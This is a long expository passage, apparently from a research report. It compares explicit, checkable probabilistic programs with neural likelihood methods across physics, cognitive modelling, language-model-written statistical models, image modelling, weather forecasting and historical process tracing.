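Another approach is to fit a formula to the simulator's output and use its likelihood. In synthetic likelihood, which the statistician Simon Wood introduced in 2010, a computer runs the simulator many times at one parameter value and fits a normal distribution using the mean and variance of the summaries. Under theory A, the number of germinated seeds has mean 5 and variance 2.5. The matching normal density at seven seeds is 0.113, compared with the correct probability of 0.117. At ten seeds it is 0.0017, which is 74% too high.

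Neural likelihood estimation replaces the normal distribution with a neural network trained on simulated data. One common type of network, the normalising flow, starts with a simple distribution and transforms it through a series of reversible steps. Because each step stretches the distribution by a known amount, anyone can calculate the final density at any point, and it integrates to 1 by construction.

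A checker could therefore evaluate a fitted formula at the observed data and confirm that it is normalised. But the score applies to the formula, which is in effect a separate theory from the simulator. A checker can test whether the two match across all possible data only by running more simulations. A high score would show that the formula predicts well, but it would not establish the likelihood of the simulator's mechanism.

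Neural ratio estimation compares two theories without calculating a likelihood for either. Suppose a network is trained on many simulated trays, half from theory A and half from theory B, to estimate the probability that a tray came from A. For the gardener's tray, a perfectly trained network would return 56%, the posterior probability of A with equal priors. Expressed as odds, that is 1320 to 1024, which is the likelihood ratio. The same method works for simulators whose likelihoods nobody can calculate.

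Real classifiers are imperfect, and Cranmer and colleagues list several ways to test them. For example, the estimated ratio of B's likelihood to A's should average 1 over trays simulated from theory A. They warn that an estimator can pass such tests and still be wrong.

A checker can get a firmer guarantee by treating the network's output as an arbitrary score. It simulates 999 trays from theory A and ranks them with the real one by score, breaking ties at random. If theory A is true, the real tray has exactly a 1% chance of being in the top ten, however bad the network is, so a top-ten place is evidence against theory A.

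This argument requires that nobody used the observed data to train the network. *Sequential SBI for Resonance Searches at the LHC* (2026) describes a method that uses the observed data to decide where to run more simulations. That makes the network more accurate where it matters, but the ranking guarantee would fail unless the checker repeated the whole procedure for every simulated data set.

### Noisy estimates with an exact target

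Pseudo-marginal methods let an MCMC sampler use random estimates of the likelihood and still target the exact posterior. Mark Beaumont used the idea in population genetics in 2003, and Christophe Andrieu and Gareth Roberts developed the general theory in 2009.

Suppose a ball lands in bin 12 of a Galton board where each bounce depends on all the earlier ones. For any parameter value θ, a program can simulate 1,000 balls and compute the share that land in bin 12, which is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. A Metropolis–Hastings sampler can use these estimates in place of likelihoods if they are never negative and the sampler keeps the estimate for its current θ until it moves to a new one.

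One might expect the noise to blur the result. It doesn't, because we can treat the random numbers u behind each estimate L̂ as another unknown. The sampler then explores pairs of θ and u, with density proportional to

prior(θ) × p(u) × L̂(θ, u)

Averaging over u turns L̂ into the exact likelihood, which leaves the prior times the likelihood.

The noise does slow the sampler down. If an estimate is ten times too high, the sampler accepts moves away from that position about a tenth as often and may stay there for a long time. With continuous data, the simulator's last step must also have a known density, such as a normal measurement error, because simulated values would never match the data exactly.

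Unbiasedness is a property of the estimator's code, so someone could prove it once in a proof assistant and a kernel could check the proof. The proof wouldn't show that a particular run of the sampler had converged, and convergence generally has no short certificate. But an unbiased estimate also supports the 95% lower bound on the marginal likelihood described earlier, and that bound doesn't depend on convergence.

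### One complete path

The probability of one complete path is often easy to calculate, even when the total over all paths is infeasible to compute. Each random choice has a known probability given the choices before it, and the path's probability is the product of these probabilities. An AI system could submit a list of choices. The checker would replay the simulator with those choices, multiply their probabilities, and check that the output equals the observed data.

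For discrete choices and data, this gives a certified lower bound on the likelihood, since the other paths can only add to the total. Submitting more paths raises the bound. On the fair Galton board, submitting one path to the middle bin proves only that the probability is at least one in 1.07 billion, while the correct value is 14.4%. To prove even half the correct value, an AI system would have to submit about 78 million paths. The bound is much better when a few paths account for most of the probability. Only one path leads to each outermost bin, so submitting that path gives the exact probability.

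Scoring theories this way would penalise those that describe irrelevant detail. A program that simulates each bounce and submits one path would score 18.9 nats lower for the middle bin than one that uses the binomial formula, although they make the same predictions.

In *Etalumis*, Baydin, Shao and colleagues (2019) recorded paths through a much larger program, Sherpa, a particle physics simulator with nearly a million lines of C++. Without any rewriting of Sherpa, their system intercepts each request for a random number, records where in the program the request came from and which distribution the number should follow, and supplies the value. This lets the system calculate the probability of a run or steer the run towards observed data. When they simulated decays of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron, they encountered about 25,000 hidden variables.

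They then tried to infer the hidden choices behind a simulated detector reading. MCMC took 115 hours on one computer. Importance sampling, with a neural network proposing the choices, took 30 minutes on 24 computers and gave closely matching results for the physical quantities they compared. It was 230 times faster in elapsed time but used only about ten times less machine time, and neither figure includes training the network on 15 million recorded runs.

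The neural network in Etalumis only searches for promising paths. The simulator supplies their probabilities, so nobody has to accept the network's output as a probability. A proof finder and a kernel divide the work in a similar way.

Etalumis still doesn't produce the kind of certificate a small checker needs. Sherpa's choices include continuous quantities such as momentum, so a single path has a probability density, which doesn't bound the likelihood. An author would have to bound whole regions of paths instead, as GuBPI does with its boxes. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) notes that even sampling the hidden paths may be infeasible when the hidden state is large. The theory is also a million lines long, so people couldn't read it the way they read the statement of a theorem.

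### The price of explicit densities at the LHC

Physicists at the LHC have long used explicit likelihoods, but they have to discard data to get them. They reduce the millions of sensor readings from each collision to tens or hundreds of quantities, and often sort the collisions into a histogram by just one of these. Each bin's count then follows a Poisson distribution whose mean comes from simulation.

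Explicit models of this kind can be very large. Galli (2026), in *Status and Prospects of the HEP Statistical Inference Ecosystem*, reports that one analysis of the Higgs boson combines more than 1,000 histograms and has over 10,000 parameters. Many analyses use models built from a fixed, documented set of components, much like a checker's list of approved distributions. Since 2019, the ATLAS experiment has published some of these models as files that other software can read.

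The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) has also measured what a neural method adds. In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H∗→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel*, it reanalysed collisions it had already studied with histograms, looking for "off-shell" Higgs bosons, which appear briefly with far more than their usual mass. These bosons interfere with other processes that leave the same particles behind, so no single quantity separates the hypotheses best at every signal strength. The new analysis used neural ratio estimation on 14 quantities per collision.

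| | Histograms | Neural ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected significance | 0.5σ | 1.3σ |
| Observed significance | 0.8σ | 2.5σ |
| Chance of so strong a result with no off-shell Higgs bosons | 21% | 0.6% |
| Signal strength (the standard theory predicts 1) | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 68% interval for signal strength | 0.02 to 2.00 | 0.33 to 1.62 |

The expected figures are the fairer comparison, because the observed result was somewhat lucky. If significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, which is a rough guide here, the histogram method would need about seven times as many collisions to match the neural one. In *Unbinning global LHC analyses*, Bahl, Plehn and Schmal (2025) also found that neural methods beat histograms in simulated studies that combined four processes.

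Histograms with more dimensions, narrower bins and better-chosen quantities recover some of the lost information, and ATLAS notes that the rival CMS experiment has used all three. The seven-fold gap is therefore better attributed to ATLAS's particular histograms than to explicit densities in general.

The neural result is much harder to check. ATLAS trained between 100 and 700 networks for each likelihood ratio and tested them in several ways. For instance, it confirmed that they recovered known signal strengths from simulated data, and that another network could not distinguish reweighted simulations from genuine ones. But ATLAS calculated the significance from artificial experiments created by resampling simulated collisions with weights from the same networks. The 2.5σ therefore depends on the networks being accurate.

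Repeating the calculation also takes substantial computing resources. According to *Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), each search for the best-fitting parameters takes roughly 10 to 20 hours of processor time and 100 to 500 GB. Galli lists a standard file format for neural models as an open problem.

### Language models that write simulators

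*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSMC, which comes close to the setup a checker would need. Language models write scientific theories as readable simulators, and ModelSMC weights each simulator by its estimated marginal likelihood.

ModelSMC usually keeps 50 programs and runs for 15 rounds. In each round it can copy promising programs and drop poor ones. A language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, then rewrites about ten programs using feedback on earlier versions. To score a new program, the system runs it 1,000 to 5,000 times with different parameter values. A neural network uses these runs to estimate the density of the real data at each parameter value, and the system averages these estimates.

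Wahl and colleagues tested ModelSMC on three problems:

- **Epidemic.** The system had to reconstruct a standard model of susceptible, infected and recovered people from 100 simulated outbreaks.
- **Kidney.** They removed the mechanism for the hormone aldosterone from a published kidney model. The system had to replace it using 40 measurements from a 1972 experiment.
- **Neuron.** The system had to improve a standard model of nerve cells, using ten recordings from mouse cortex that the researchers had reduced to seven summary statistics each.

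The programs it found are interpretable. In the kidney task, they closely resembled the published mechanism, although that mechanism may have been in the language model's training data. In the neuron task, most programs added the M-type current, a slow potassium current. Programs with this current ranked first in nine of ten runs, but the paper states that versions with only this current received the lowest weights, so it is unclear which mechanism the results support.

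ModelSMC did not score better than simpler methods. The table gives the median log score of the best program from ten runs.

| Task | FunSearch+ (evolutionary search) | ModelSMC | One program, revised repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 48,794 | 45,835 | 57,028 |
| Kidney | Not run | −42.9 | −36.5 |
| Neuron | −254.6 | −256.0 | −243.3 |

Revising a single program gave the best median on all three tasks. Most of the differences could be due to chance, but on the kidney task the 90% confidence intervals for the two methods don't overlap. Wahl and colleagues describe the performance as comparable and argue that the main benefit is a weighted set of theories instead of a single best guess.

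Those weights are hard to interpret as posterior probabilities. Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ModelSMC converges to the correct posterior, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods and a language model that could propose every plausible theory. The real system uses the network's estimates of the likelihoods. Its prior is whatever the language model tends to write, which nobody can calculate, and the feedback that guides the rewriting comes from the same data that later determine the weights. A checker could rerun the programs and the network but could not confirm that the weights were correct.

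The epidemic scores show how a neural estimate can go wrong. The data are whole numbers of people, so no log score should be above zero. ModelSMC's score of 45,835 is possible only because the system divides the counts by the population and treats the results as continuous. The three groups always add up to the whole population, so the true distribution has no density in the space the network uses. A network can keep raising its score by concentrating more tightly on the allowed values, and differences of thousands of nats may partly reflect how tightly it does this.

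The true epidemic program doesn't need a neural estimate. The data record the sizes of all three groups at each of 60 steps, so we can work out exactly how many people caught the disease and how many recovered at each step. For given infection and recovery rates, the likelihood is a product of 120 binomial probabilities. Every infected person has the same unknown probability of recovering at each step, just as every seed in theory B has the same unknown probability of germinating, so averaging over the recovery rate takes the same kind of integral that gave 1/1320.

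## How much predictive accuracy do explicit programs lose?

Even a theory with an exact likelihood, such as the binomial epidemic model, may predict new data less accurately than a neural network. If scientists accepted only theories that a checker can verify, they would give up that extra accuracy.

### Measuring the loss

Suppose each new observation y comes from an unknown true distribution p. An opaque predictor gives it probability q(y), and the best program anyone has found gives it g(y). The accuracy loss is the expected difference between their log scores:

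loss = E[log q(y)] − E[log g(y)] = KL(p‖g) − KL(p‖q)

E is the average over observations drawn from p. KL(p‖g) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, and equals E[log p(y)] − E[log g(y)]. Both divergences contain E[log p(y)], which cancels, so researchers can estimate the loss without knowing p by scoring both models on the same fresh data. A negative loss means the program predicts better.

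For example, suppose 70% of seeds germinate, a network predicts 64%, and the best program found, theory A, predicts 50%. The divergence is 0.082 for the program and 0.008 for the network, so the loss is 0.074 nats per seed. Over 100 seeds the loss is about 7.4 nats, and the evidence would typically favour the network by about 1,700 to 1.

The loss has three possible sources:

- The language may not allow any program as good as the network.
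- The search may have missed a better program.
- The software may only approximate the probabilities that the program defines.

Let b be the best program the language allows, and let f be the program found, with its probabilities computed exactly. The loss is then the sum of a language part, a search part and an inference part:

loss = [KL(p‖b) − KL(p‖q)] + [KL(p‖f) − KL(p‖b)] + [KL(p‖g) − KL(p‖f)]

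If the gardener's language allows only rates that are multiples of 1/4, its best program predicts 75%, which has a divergence of 0.006. The language part is then −0.002, the search part is 0.076 and the inference part is zero. Even in this crude language, a better search would have found a program that predicts more accurately than the network.

The language part of the loss is never positive for a general-purpose language, because a neural network is itself a program. If the network's outputs are normalised, a checker could rerun it on the data and confirm its log score. But nobody could read it as a theory, and a prior that favours short programs would penalise it heavily, by about 11 billion nats for a billion 16-bit weights. The loss that matters here comes from requiring programs to be short and readable, or to use a restricted language such as SafeStan's.

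### Predicting choices

Experiments on how people and animals learn from rewards offer the closest comparison. A subject repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards vary, and a model predicts each choice from the earlier ones. A typical program updates a few stored numbers after each trial, then gives each option a probability. Such a program has no hidden paths to add up, so a checker could rerun it and multiply the probabilities it gave to the subject's actual choices.

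In February 2025, explicit programs still predicted behavior less accurately than neural networks. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025) modeled rats choosing between two options using FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful programs. The resulting programs beat the best handcrafted model, but a simple neural network significantly outperformed them. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to three species, and its programs also beat the handcrafted models.

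By May 2026 the gap had mostly closed. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaEvolve, a newer evolutionary search, on five datasets. They compared the best programs with handcrafted models and with recurrent neural networks, which carry a learned memory from one trial to the next. The table shows the programs' advantage on subjects whose data the search had not used.

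| Dataset | Over the handcrafted model | Over the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing among four keys | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats choosing between two ports | +0.50 | No significant difference |
| Flies choosing between two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys choosing among three images | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats in a two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

The units are percentage points of normalised likelihood, the geometric average of the probabilities a model assigned to subjects' actual choices. Across the five datasets, the average difference between programs and networks was only 0.05 points. The monkey result is partly due to the network's poor performance. It predicted choices less accurately than even the handcrafted model, probably because that dataset was small.

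A gap of 0.9 percentage points can still matter. If a network gave people's choices an average probability of 60.9% and a program gave them 60.0%, the program would lose 0.015 nats per choice. After 1,000 choices, the evidence would favour the network by about three million to one.

The 2025 and 2026 programs had the same general form, so much of the earlier gap was probably search loss. The 2026 search used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to rewrite the programs, and a stronger model might find better ones.

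Making the programs readable reduced their accuracy further. A checker can handle an unreadable program, but people need a readable one to judge whether the theory makes sense. The best-fitting programs were long and repetitive, and scored about 13 times as high as the handcrafted models on a standard measure of code complexity. Kasenberg and colleagues searched for simpler versions that kept a set share of the improvement over the handcrafted model. Versions that had to keep only half of it were about a tenth as complex as the best-fitting programs and easy to understand, while those that had to keep 90% were often impossible to understand fully. On the human data, giving up half the improvement would mean losing about 2.9 points, three times the gap between the best program and the network.

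A compromise is to use a neural network to represent only the learning rule. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) reports that this approach predicted held-out choices by mice significantly better than existing methods.

### Separating search from language

Researchers can measure search loss directly only when they can try every program. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with ARC, a set of puzzles in which people infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The researchers took a program that solves each puzzle and looked for small edits that would make it produce a particular person's wrong answer.

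Trying all of the roughly 16 million one-line edits reproduced 25.8% of the wrong answers on one set of puzzles. A language model, which could change several lines at once, reproduced 52.5% with 15 attempts per answer. It also found 89% of the matching one-line edits that the exhaustive search found. For the remaining answers, it isn't clear whether the programming language lacks the right rule, the search missed it, or the person made a slip.

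These figures measure what the programs can express, not how well they predict, because the language model was given each wrong answer before it searched for a program. The programs are also deterministic. Each gives one answer probability 1 and every other answer 0, so a single wrong prediction makes its log score minus infinity. A theory of this kind needs an explicit error rate before anyone can compare it with a network.

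Methods that search a small language thoroughly are limited by what that language can express. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) notes this limit in symbolic regression, which searches for equations. It also notes that searches guided by language models are very general but inherit biases from their training data.

*Stochastic Summaries* (Stanek and Murali, 2026) removed most of the inference loss by restricting the language. Its programs generate tree-shaped data, and the size of the tree limits how many random choices could have produced it. For example, suppose a program flips a fair coin at each point to decide whether to stop or split into two branches. The program has no maximum running time, but a particular tree with two splits and three endpoints takes five flips, so its probability is 1/32.

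Stanek and Murali learned such programs from 10 to 300 real examples, then used each program to generate a large artificial dataset. On average, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) pretrained on the artificial data fitted the real data better than the program did. Since the programs' likelihoods can be computed exactly, the gap must come mainly from the language the programs are written in and the search for them. But the transformer had learned from the program's output, so this result doesn't show that a network trained only on the few real examples would also beat the program.

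### Competing with expert statisticians

Language models can also write conventional statistical models. In 2024, Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman introduced an early system that later work calls BoxLM. *AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which one agent explores the data and criticises fitted models, while another writes and fits new Stan programs. The table compares both systems with expert-written Stan models. Each score estimates a model's total log score when it predicts each observation from all the others.

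| Dataset | Expert | BoxLM | AgentBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.70 | −30.89 | −30.51 |
| Lengths of dugongs | 22.52 | 23.42 | 24.90 |
| Deaths after surgery in 12 hospitals | −40.29 | −38.97 | −38.49 |
| Peregrine falcons, 1964–2003 | −142.19 | −152.59 | −148.23 |
| Radon in 12,573 houses | −17,020 | Could not run | −16,286 |

AgentBayes beat the expert on four of the five datasets and lost on the falcon data by 6.0 nats, or 0.15 nats per year of data. Its small wins are weak evidence because the system explored all the data before writing its models, then selected the highest-scoring model and reported that same score. Its advantage of 734 nats on the radon data is too large to attribute so easily to this procedure.

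Much of the radon gain came from errors in data preparation. About 2% of houses had the floor number 9, probably a code for a missing value, but the expert model treated it as a real floor. Other houses were in the wrong group because counties in different states shared a name. AgentBayes detected both odd patterns and adjusted its model, although it didn't identify the cause of the second. A checker would have accepted the expert's likelihood too, since the mistakes were in the observation model.

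Farhang and colleagues also compared AgentBayes with two systems that look for a single equation. On the radon data, AgentBayes explained 33% of the variation and the better of the two other systems explained 17%. Language loss is a likely cause of the gap, because a single equation can't easily represent houses grouped within counties. But the models were tested on the same data they were fitted to, which favours more flexible models.

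None of these rivals was a neural network, so the results show that AI systems can write statistical models as well as experts can, but not how much accuracy explicit programs lose compared with neural networks. Justin Domke's Large Language Bayes (2025) averages over many machine-written programs, much as the gardener averaged theories A and B, but it also leaves this question open.

BoxingGym, a 2025 benchmark from Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, includes a more direct comparison. Language models chose experiments in ten simulated settings and predicted new results. Adding an explicit statistical model did not reliably improve their performance. The main language model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

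### Programs written on demand

An AI system can also write a new program for each question. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) tested this on short stories about sports tournaments. A typical question asked how strong an athlete was, or which team would win the next race. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a probabilistic program for the story, and software computed the answer from it. In a second, Llama answered directly, and in a third, it reasoned in words before answering.

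The programs' answers were generally closer to people's than the language model's own answers were. This advantage was largest when the stories included new details that other participants had invented, such as an injury or an energy drink. In the biathlon stories, the two approaches matched people about equally well. The language model alone sometimes overreacted to surprises, so that one unexpected loss could reverse its assessment of two runners. The programs often failed to represent an injury that affected only later matches, until the researchers supplied code for reasoning about the order of events.

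Wong and colleagues measured agreement with people, not accuracy, because the fictional athletes had no true strengths. They expected stronger language models to give better direct answers and to write better programs, so it isn't clear how the gap between the two would change.

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated almost 15,000 scenarios, had a language model write a program for each, and treated the program's posterior as the correct answer. Gemini's direct answers were further from these posteriors than the answers of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model. But the programs contain assumptions that the scenarios don't state, so a model could score badly by making different but equally reasonable assumptions.

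When Zhang and colleagues trained small models on the programs' posteriors, the models' answers moved closer to those of programs not used in training. The models also improved on OpenEstimate, a separate test of numerical estimation. This training uses explicit programs to make an opaque scorer more accurate, but a checker still can't verify the scorer's individual answers.

### Images and weather

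Modelling images is a test of whether exact likelihoods can scale. A probabilistic circuit represents a distribution over many variables. It adds and multiplies probabilities like the circuits used for certified counting, but its sums are averages, with weights that add up to 1. For example, suppose two seeds come from a packet that is equally likely to be good, with each seed having a 90% chance of germinating, or bad, with each having a 30% chance. The circuit averages the two cases, so the probability that both seeds germinate is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.45. These rules keep the circuit normalised, and a checker can compute any likelihood in one pass.

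In 2023 Xuejie Liu, Anji Liu and colleagues trained circuits on ImageNet32, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Their best circuit needed 4.06 bits per colour value, where lower is better. Glow, a normalising flow from 2018, needed 4.09. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, needed at most 3.72 (diffusion models usually give only a bound on the likelihood).

The gap is 0.34 bits per colour value, and each image has 3,072 colour values, so the circuit loses at least 724 nats per image. The circuit is easy to check, but it has so many weights that it is no more readable than the diffusion model.

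Learned predictors have also overtaken explicit mechanisms in some sciences. King cites protein structure as the most prominent example. In weather forecasting, Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in December 2024 that their neural network GenCast beat the leading European physical forecasting system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The European forecasting centre has run its own learned ensemble alongside the physical one since July 2025.

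This comparison is more informative about mechanisms than about checkable programs, because weather simulators don't give an explicit likelihood and the researchers used a different score for probability forecasts. GenCast was also trained on historical records reconstructed with the help of a physical model, so its success depends partly on the explicit physics that it outperformed.

### Where explicit models keep up

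| Task | Explicit model | Opaque rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by people and animals (Kasenberg and colleagues) | Discovered program | Recurrent network | About equal on average |
| Tree-shaped data (Stanek and Murali) | Learned program | Transformer pretrained on the program's output | Transformer better on average |
| Sports stories (Wong and colleagues) | Program written for each story | Language model alone | Program generally closer to people's answers |
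| Simulated experiments (BoxingGym) | Language model with a statistical model | Language model alone | No reliable difference |
| Small photographs | Probabilistic circuit | Diffusion model | Diffusion model better by at least 724 nats per image |
| Weather up to 15 days ahead | Physical simulation | GenCast | GenCast better on 97.2% of measures |
| Off-shell Higgs bosons (ATLAS) | Histograms | Neural ratios | Neural method more sensitive |

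Explicit programs do best when data are scarce and each observation is simple, such as a choice among a few options. They lose the most accuracy when each observation contains thousands of related values and training examples are plentiful.

Explicit mechanisms may also predict better in conditions outside the training data. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the European centre's physical model still beat several leading learned models at forecasting record-breaking extremes. GenCast wasn't among them. A network's training data include few or no examples of such weather, but the equations of fluid flow still apply.

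Explicit programs have a similar advantage in principle when someone intervenes. If a gardener sterilises the soil, a program with a variable for fungus can set it to zero and leave everything else unchanged. A network trained only on untreated trays has no obvious equivalent. But the program's forecast will be right only if its mechanism is right, and two programs with the same log score on untreated trays can give different forecasts for sterilised ones.

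None of the comparisons in the table tests an intervention, but Kasenberg and colleagues used their programs to predict patterns that nobody had looked for. For example, some programs implied that after someone has pressed the same key many times, a single different choice erases the tendency to return to it, and the researchers found this pattern in the existing data. They suggest that a stronger test would be to run new behavioural experiments, or to disrupt particular brain regions and see whether behaviour changes as the programs predict.

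## Which theories resist being written with explicit probabilities?

Someone has to write a theory as a program before anyone can compare its accuracy with a neural network's. Expressive coverage is the share of theories or questions that people can write as programs the checker accepts. Karwowski and colleagues estimated 62% coverage for SafeStan, but their sample was favourable because every model in it was already a Stan program. Most explanations in history, politics and law have never been written as Stan programs, and some may not fit that form.

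### A tax reform in four lines

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single cases from detailed evidence, such as memos, interviews and newspaper reports. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) recast the method in terms of priors and likelihoods. They then reworked part of Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites, an exercise they call the first of its kind.

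An invented case of the same sort shows what a checker would need. Suppose a government raises taxes on the rich, and a historian thinks the conservative opposition gave way because public appeals to fairness had made resistance too costly. A rival explanation is that the treasury was running out of money. The main evidence is a private memo in which the conservative leader worries about how a "no" vote would look. As a program, the comparison might be:

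```
def tax_reform(memo):
    cause = sample(Categorical({"fairness": 1/2, "revenue": 1/2}))
    observe(Memo(cause), memo)
    return cause
```

The structure is as simple as the choice between theories A and B for the seed tray. The difficulty is `Memo(cause)`, which, for each cause, has to give a probability to every document the leader might have written.

The historian could avoid this by replacing the memo with a yes-or-no variable, such as whether it mentions public opinion. A checker could handle that easily. But the variable leaves out the memo's wording, date and recipient, and the historian chose it after reading the memo. Another reader might also have given the variable a different value.

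Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Suppose the historian thinks the memo would mention public opinion with probability 0.6 if fairness was the cause and 0.2 if revenue was. The posterior for fairness is then 75%. A colleague who thinks politicians nearly always mention public opinion might change the 0.2 to 0.5, which lowers the posterior to 55%. A checker would accept both calculations. The gardener doesn't have this problem with theory A, because theory A is a claim about a probability and the likelihood follows from it. The historian's explanation doesn't imply a probability for the memo, and nobody can rerun the reform many times to measure how often the memo mentions public opinion.

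Small disagreements like this compound. With five independent pieces of evidence like the memo, the historian's numbers would favour fairness by 243 to 1 and the colleague's by about 2.5 to 1. The pieces may also not be independent, since a newspaper report may rely on the person who wrote the memo.

The program also assumes that one of its two causes is correct. If the historian sets aside a prior probability of 20% for explanations nobody has thought of, and splits the rest equally, the posterior for fairness could be anywhere from 46% to 75%, depending on how likely the memo is under the missing explanations. Nobody can calculate that likelihood. The two causes may also have worked together, and the program would need a separate entry for that.

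Finally, "too costly" is vague. A program could define it as an expected loss of ten seats, but the historian might not accept that definition, especially if the formal version did badly. This is another specification gap, and it is harder to close than most in mathematics because historians may not agree on what the informal claim means.

Fairfield and Charman concede that probabilities in qualitative social science "cannot be unambiguously specified". An earlier version of their paper, *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, warns that formal analysis may be intractable for nuanced causal models and impractical beyond illustrative examples. They still think explicit analysis can train researchers' intuition and show exactly where they disagree. In the tax case, it would show that the two historians disagree about a single number. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of their later book, Bennett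 (2022) quotes a similar defence from Macartan Humphreys, that researchers had to make these judgments anyway and Bayesian analysis makes them more transparent and reliable. This is a good reason to write the program, but the arithmetic takes one line, so there is little reason to build a checker for it.

Some historical questions fit the format well. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to judge whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote 12 disputed Federalist papers. There were only two serious candidates, and both had left enough other writing to estimate how often each used particular words. Whether a theory can be written in this format therefore depends more on the question it addresses than on its academic field.

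### How often do language models write sound programs?

When the data are already numbers, language models can often write the program, though early results were poor. Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) tested small models of up to 8 billion weights on five datasets. Only 10% to 11% of the PyMC programs the models wrote without help ran and produced samples. Forcing the models to follow Python's grammar raised this to 21%, and the paper's method, RefineStat, raised it to between 45% and 50%.

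RefineStat checks each statement as the language model writes it. For instance, it rejects distributions that don't exist and standard deviations that can't be positive, and has the model try again. It then runs the program and applies seven diagnostic tests, most of which check whether the sampler worked properly. If a program fails too many, the language model rewrites the likelihood or the prior.

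A program can pass all seven tests and still be a poor theory. On data on dugong lengths, one model's RefineStat programs typically passed every test but had a log score of 8.35, compared with 22.43 for an expert's program. Kanda and colleagues left out predictive checks, which compare a model's simulated data with the real data, because these often need human judgment.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how often a program runs but is statistically wrong. They gave nine language models neutral descriptions of nine kinds of task and asked for 45 programs from each. Because they had generated the data, they could compare each program's predictions on fresh data with those of a correct program. The last column of the table gives the share of programs that both ran and passed this comparison. For GPT-4o-mini, 80% of programs ran and 53% of those passed,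 so 42% did both.

| Language model | Programs that ran | Of those, statistically wrong | Ran and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 34% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 79% | 27% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 15% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 100% | 24% | 76% |

A typical mistake is to underestimate how much data vary. If a gardener sows 100 trays with seeds from packets of different ages, a program that uses one germination rate for every tray will run and its probabilities will sum to one, but the real counts will vary more than it predicts. Ordinary software tests caught none of the faulty programs.

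In a separate test with 200 deliberately faulty programs, Xu and colleagues caught 62% by combining predictive checks with tests of the sampler, and 88% when they also had a correct program for comparison. Simulation-based calibration alone caught only 5%. It tests whether the software computes the right posterior for data simulated from the model, so a wrong model passes if the computation is right. Formally verifying the sampler would not catch a wrong model either.

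Passing a weak test can also do harm. When the researchers asked seven of the more capable models to repair 98 faulty programs, the models fixed 46% without feedback but only 36% when told that the program had passed its software tests. With feedback from the statistical checks, they fixed 84%. An AI system told only that a checker had accepted its program might likewise be less likely to improve it.

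Translating a stated model into working code is now much more reliable. Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *AI4BayesCode*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to write samplers for 136 models from descriptions in ordinary language. All 136 passed the system's validation within five attempts, and their results closely matched those of existing software where it was available. With validation switched off, only 28 of 80 samplers would have passed. Zou and colleagues warn that validated samplers may still contain hidden errors, and recommend checking important results with established software.

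None of these benchmarks includes a question like the tax reform. Zou and colleagues supplied the model in words and data simulated from it. Xu and colleagues supplied numerical data from a known process, and RefineStat used small, well-known datasets that may have been in the language models' training data. In every case, someone had already decided what to measure and how to record it. High success rates therefore show that AI systems can write programs for questions people have already made quantitative, which is a much smaller set than the questions people ask.

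### Programs that ask a language model for numbers

A hybrid program has an explicit structure but gets some of its probabilities from a language model. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) presents LLaMPPL, a Python library for writing such programs. In LLaMPPL, a language model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of one) is a distribution like any other, so a program can sample from it or observe a particular token.

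*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes DisCIPL, a system in which one language model writes a LLaMPPL program and a smaller one supplies the probabilities. Suppose the task requires the word "Glasgow" at a certain position. The program inserts the word and multiplies the draft's score by the probability the small model gave that word. After "The year begins", that probability is tiny, so the system drops the draft and continues with higher-scoring ones. With a small model of only a billion weights, DisCIPL matched and sometimes beat GPT-4o and o1 at writing text under such constraints. The program can enforce the constraints exactly, and the small model only has to score how natural the text sounds.

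The same method could fill the gap in the tax program. The program would describe one cause to a language model, observe the memo one token at a time, and repeat for the other cause. If the model always finishes its texts, this gives a normalised distribution over all possible memos. But the result would be fragile, because if each token in a 300-token memo were 1% more probable under one description than the other, the evidence would favour that cause by about 20 to 1, and the difference might come from the style of the descriptions.

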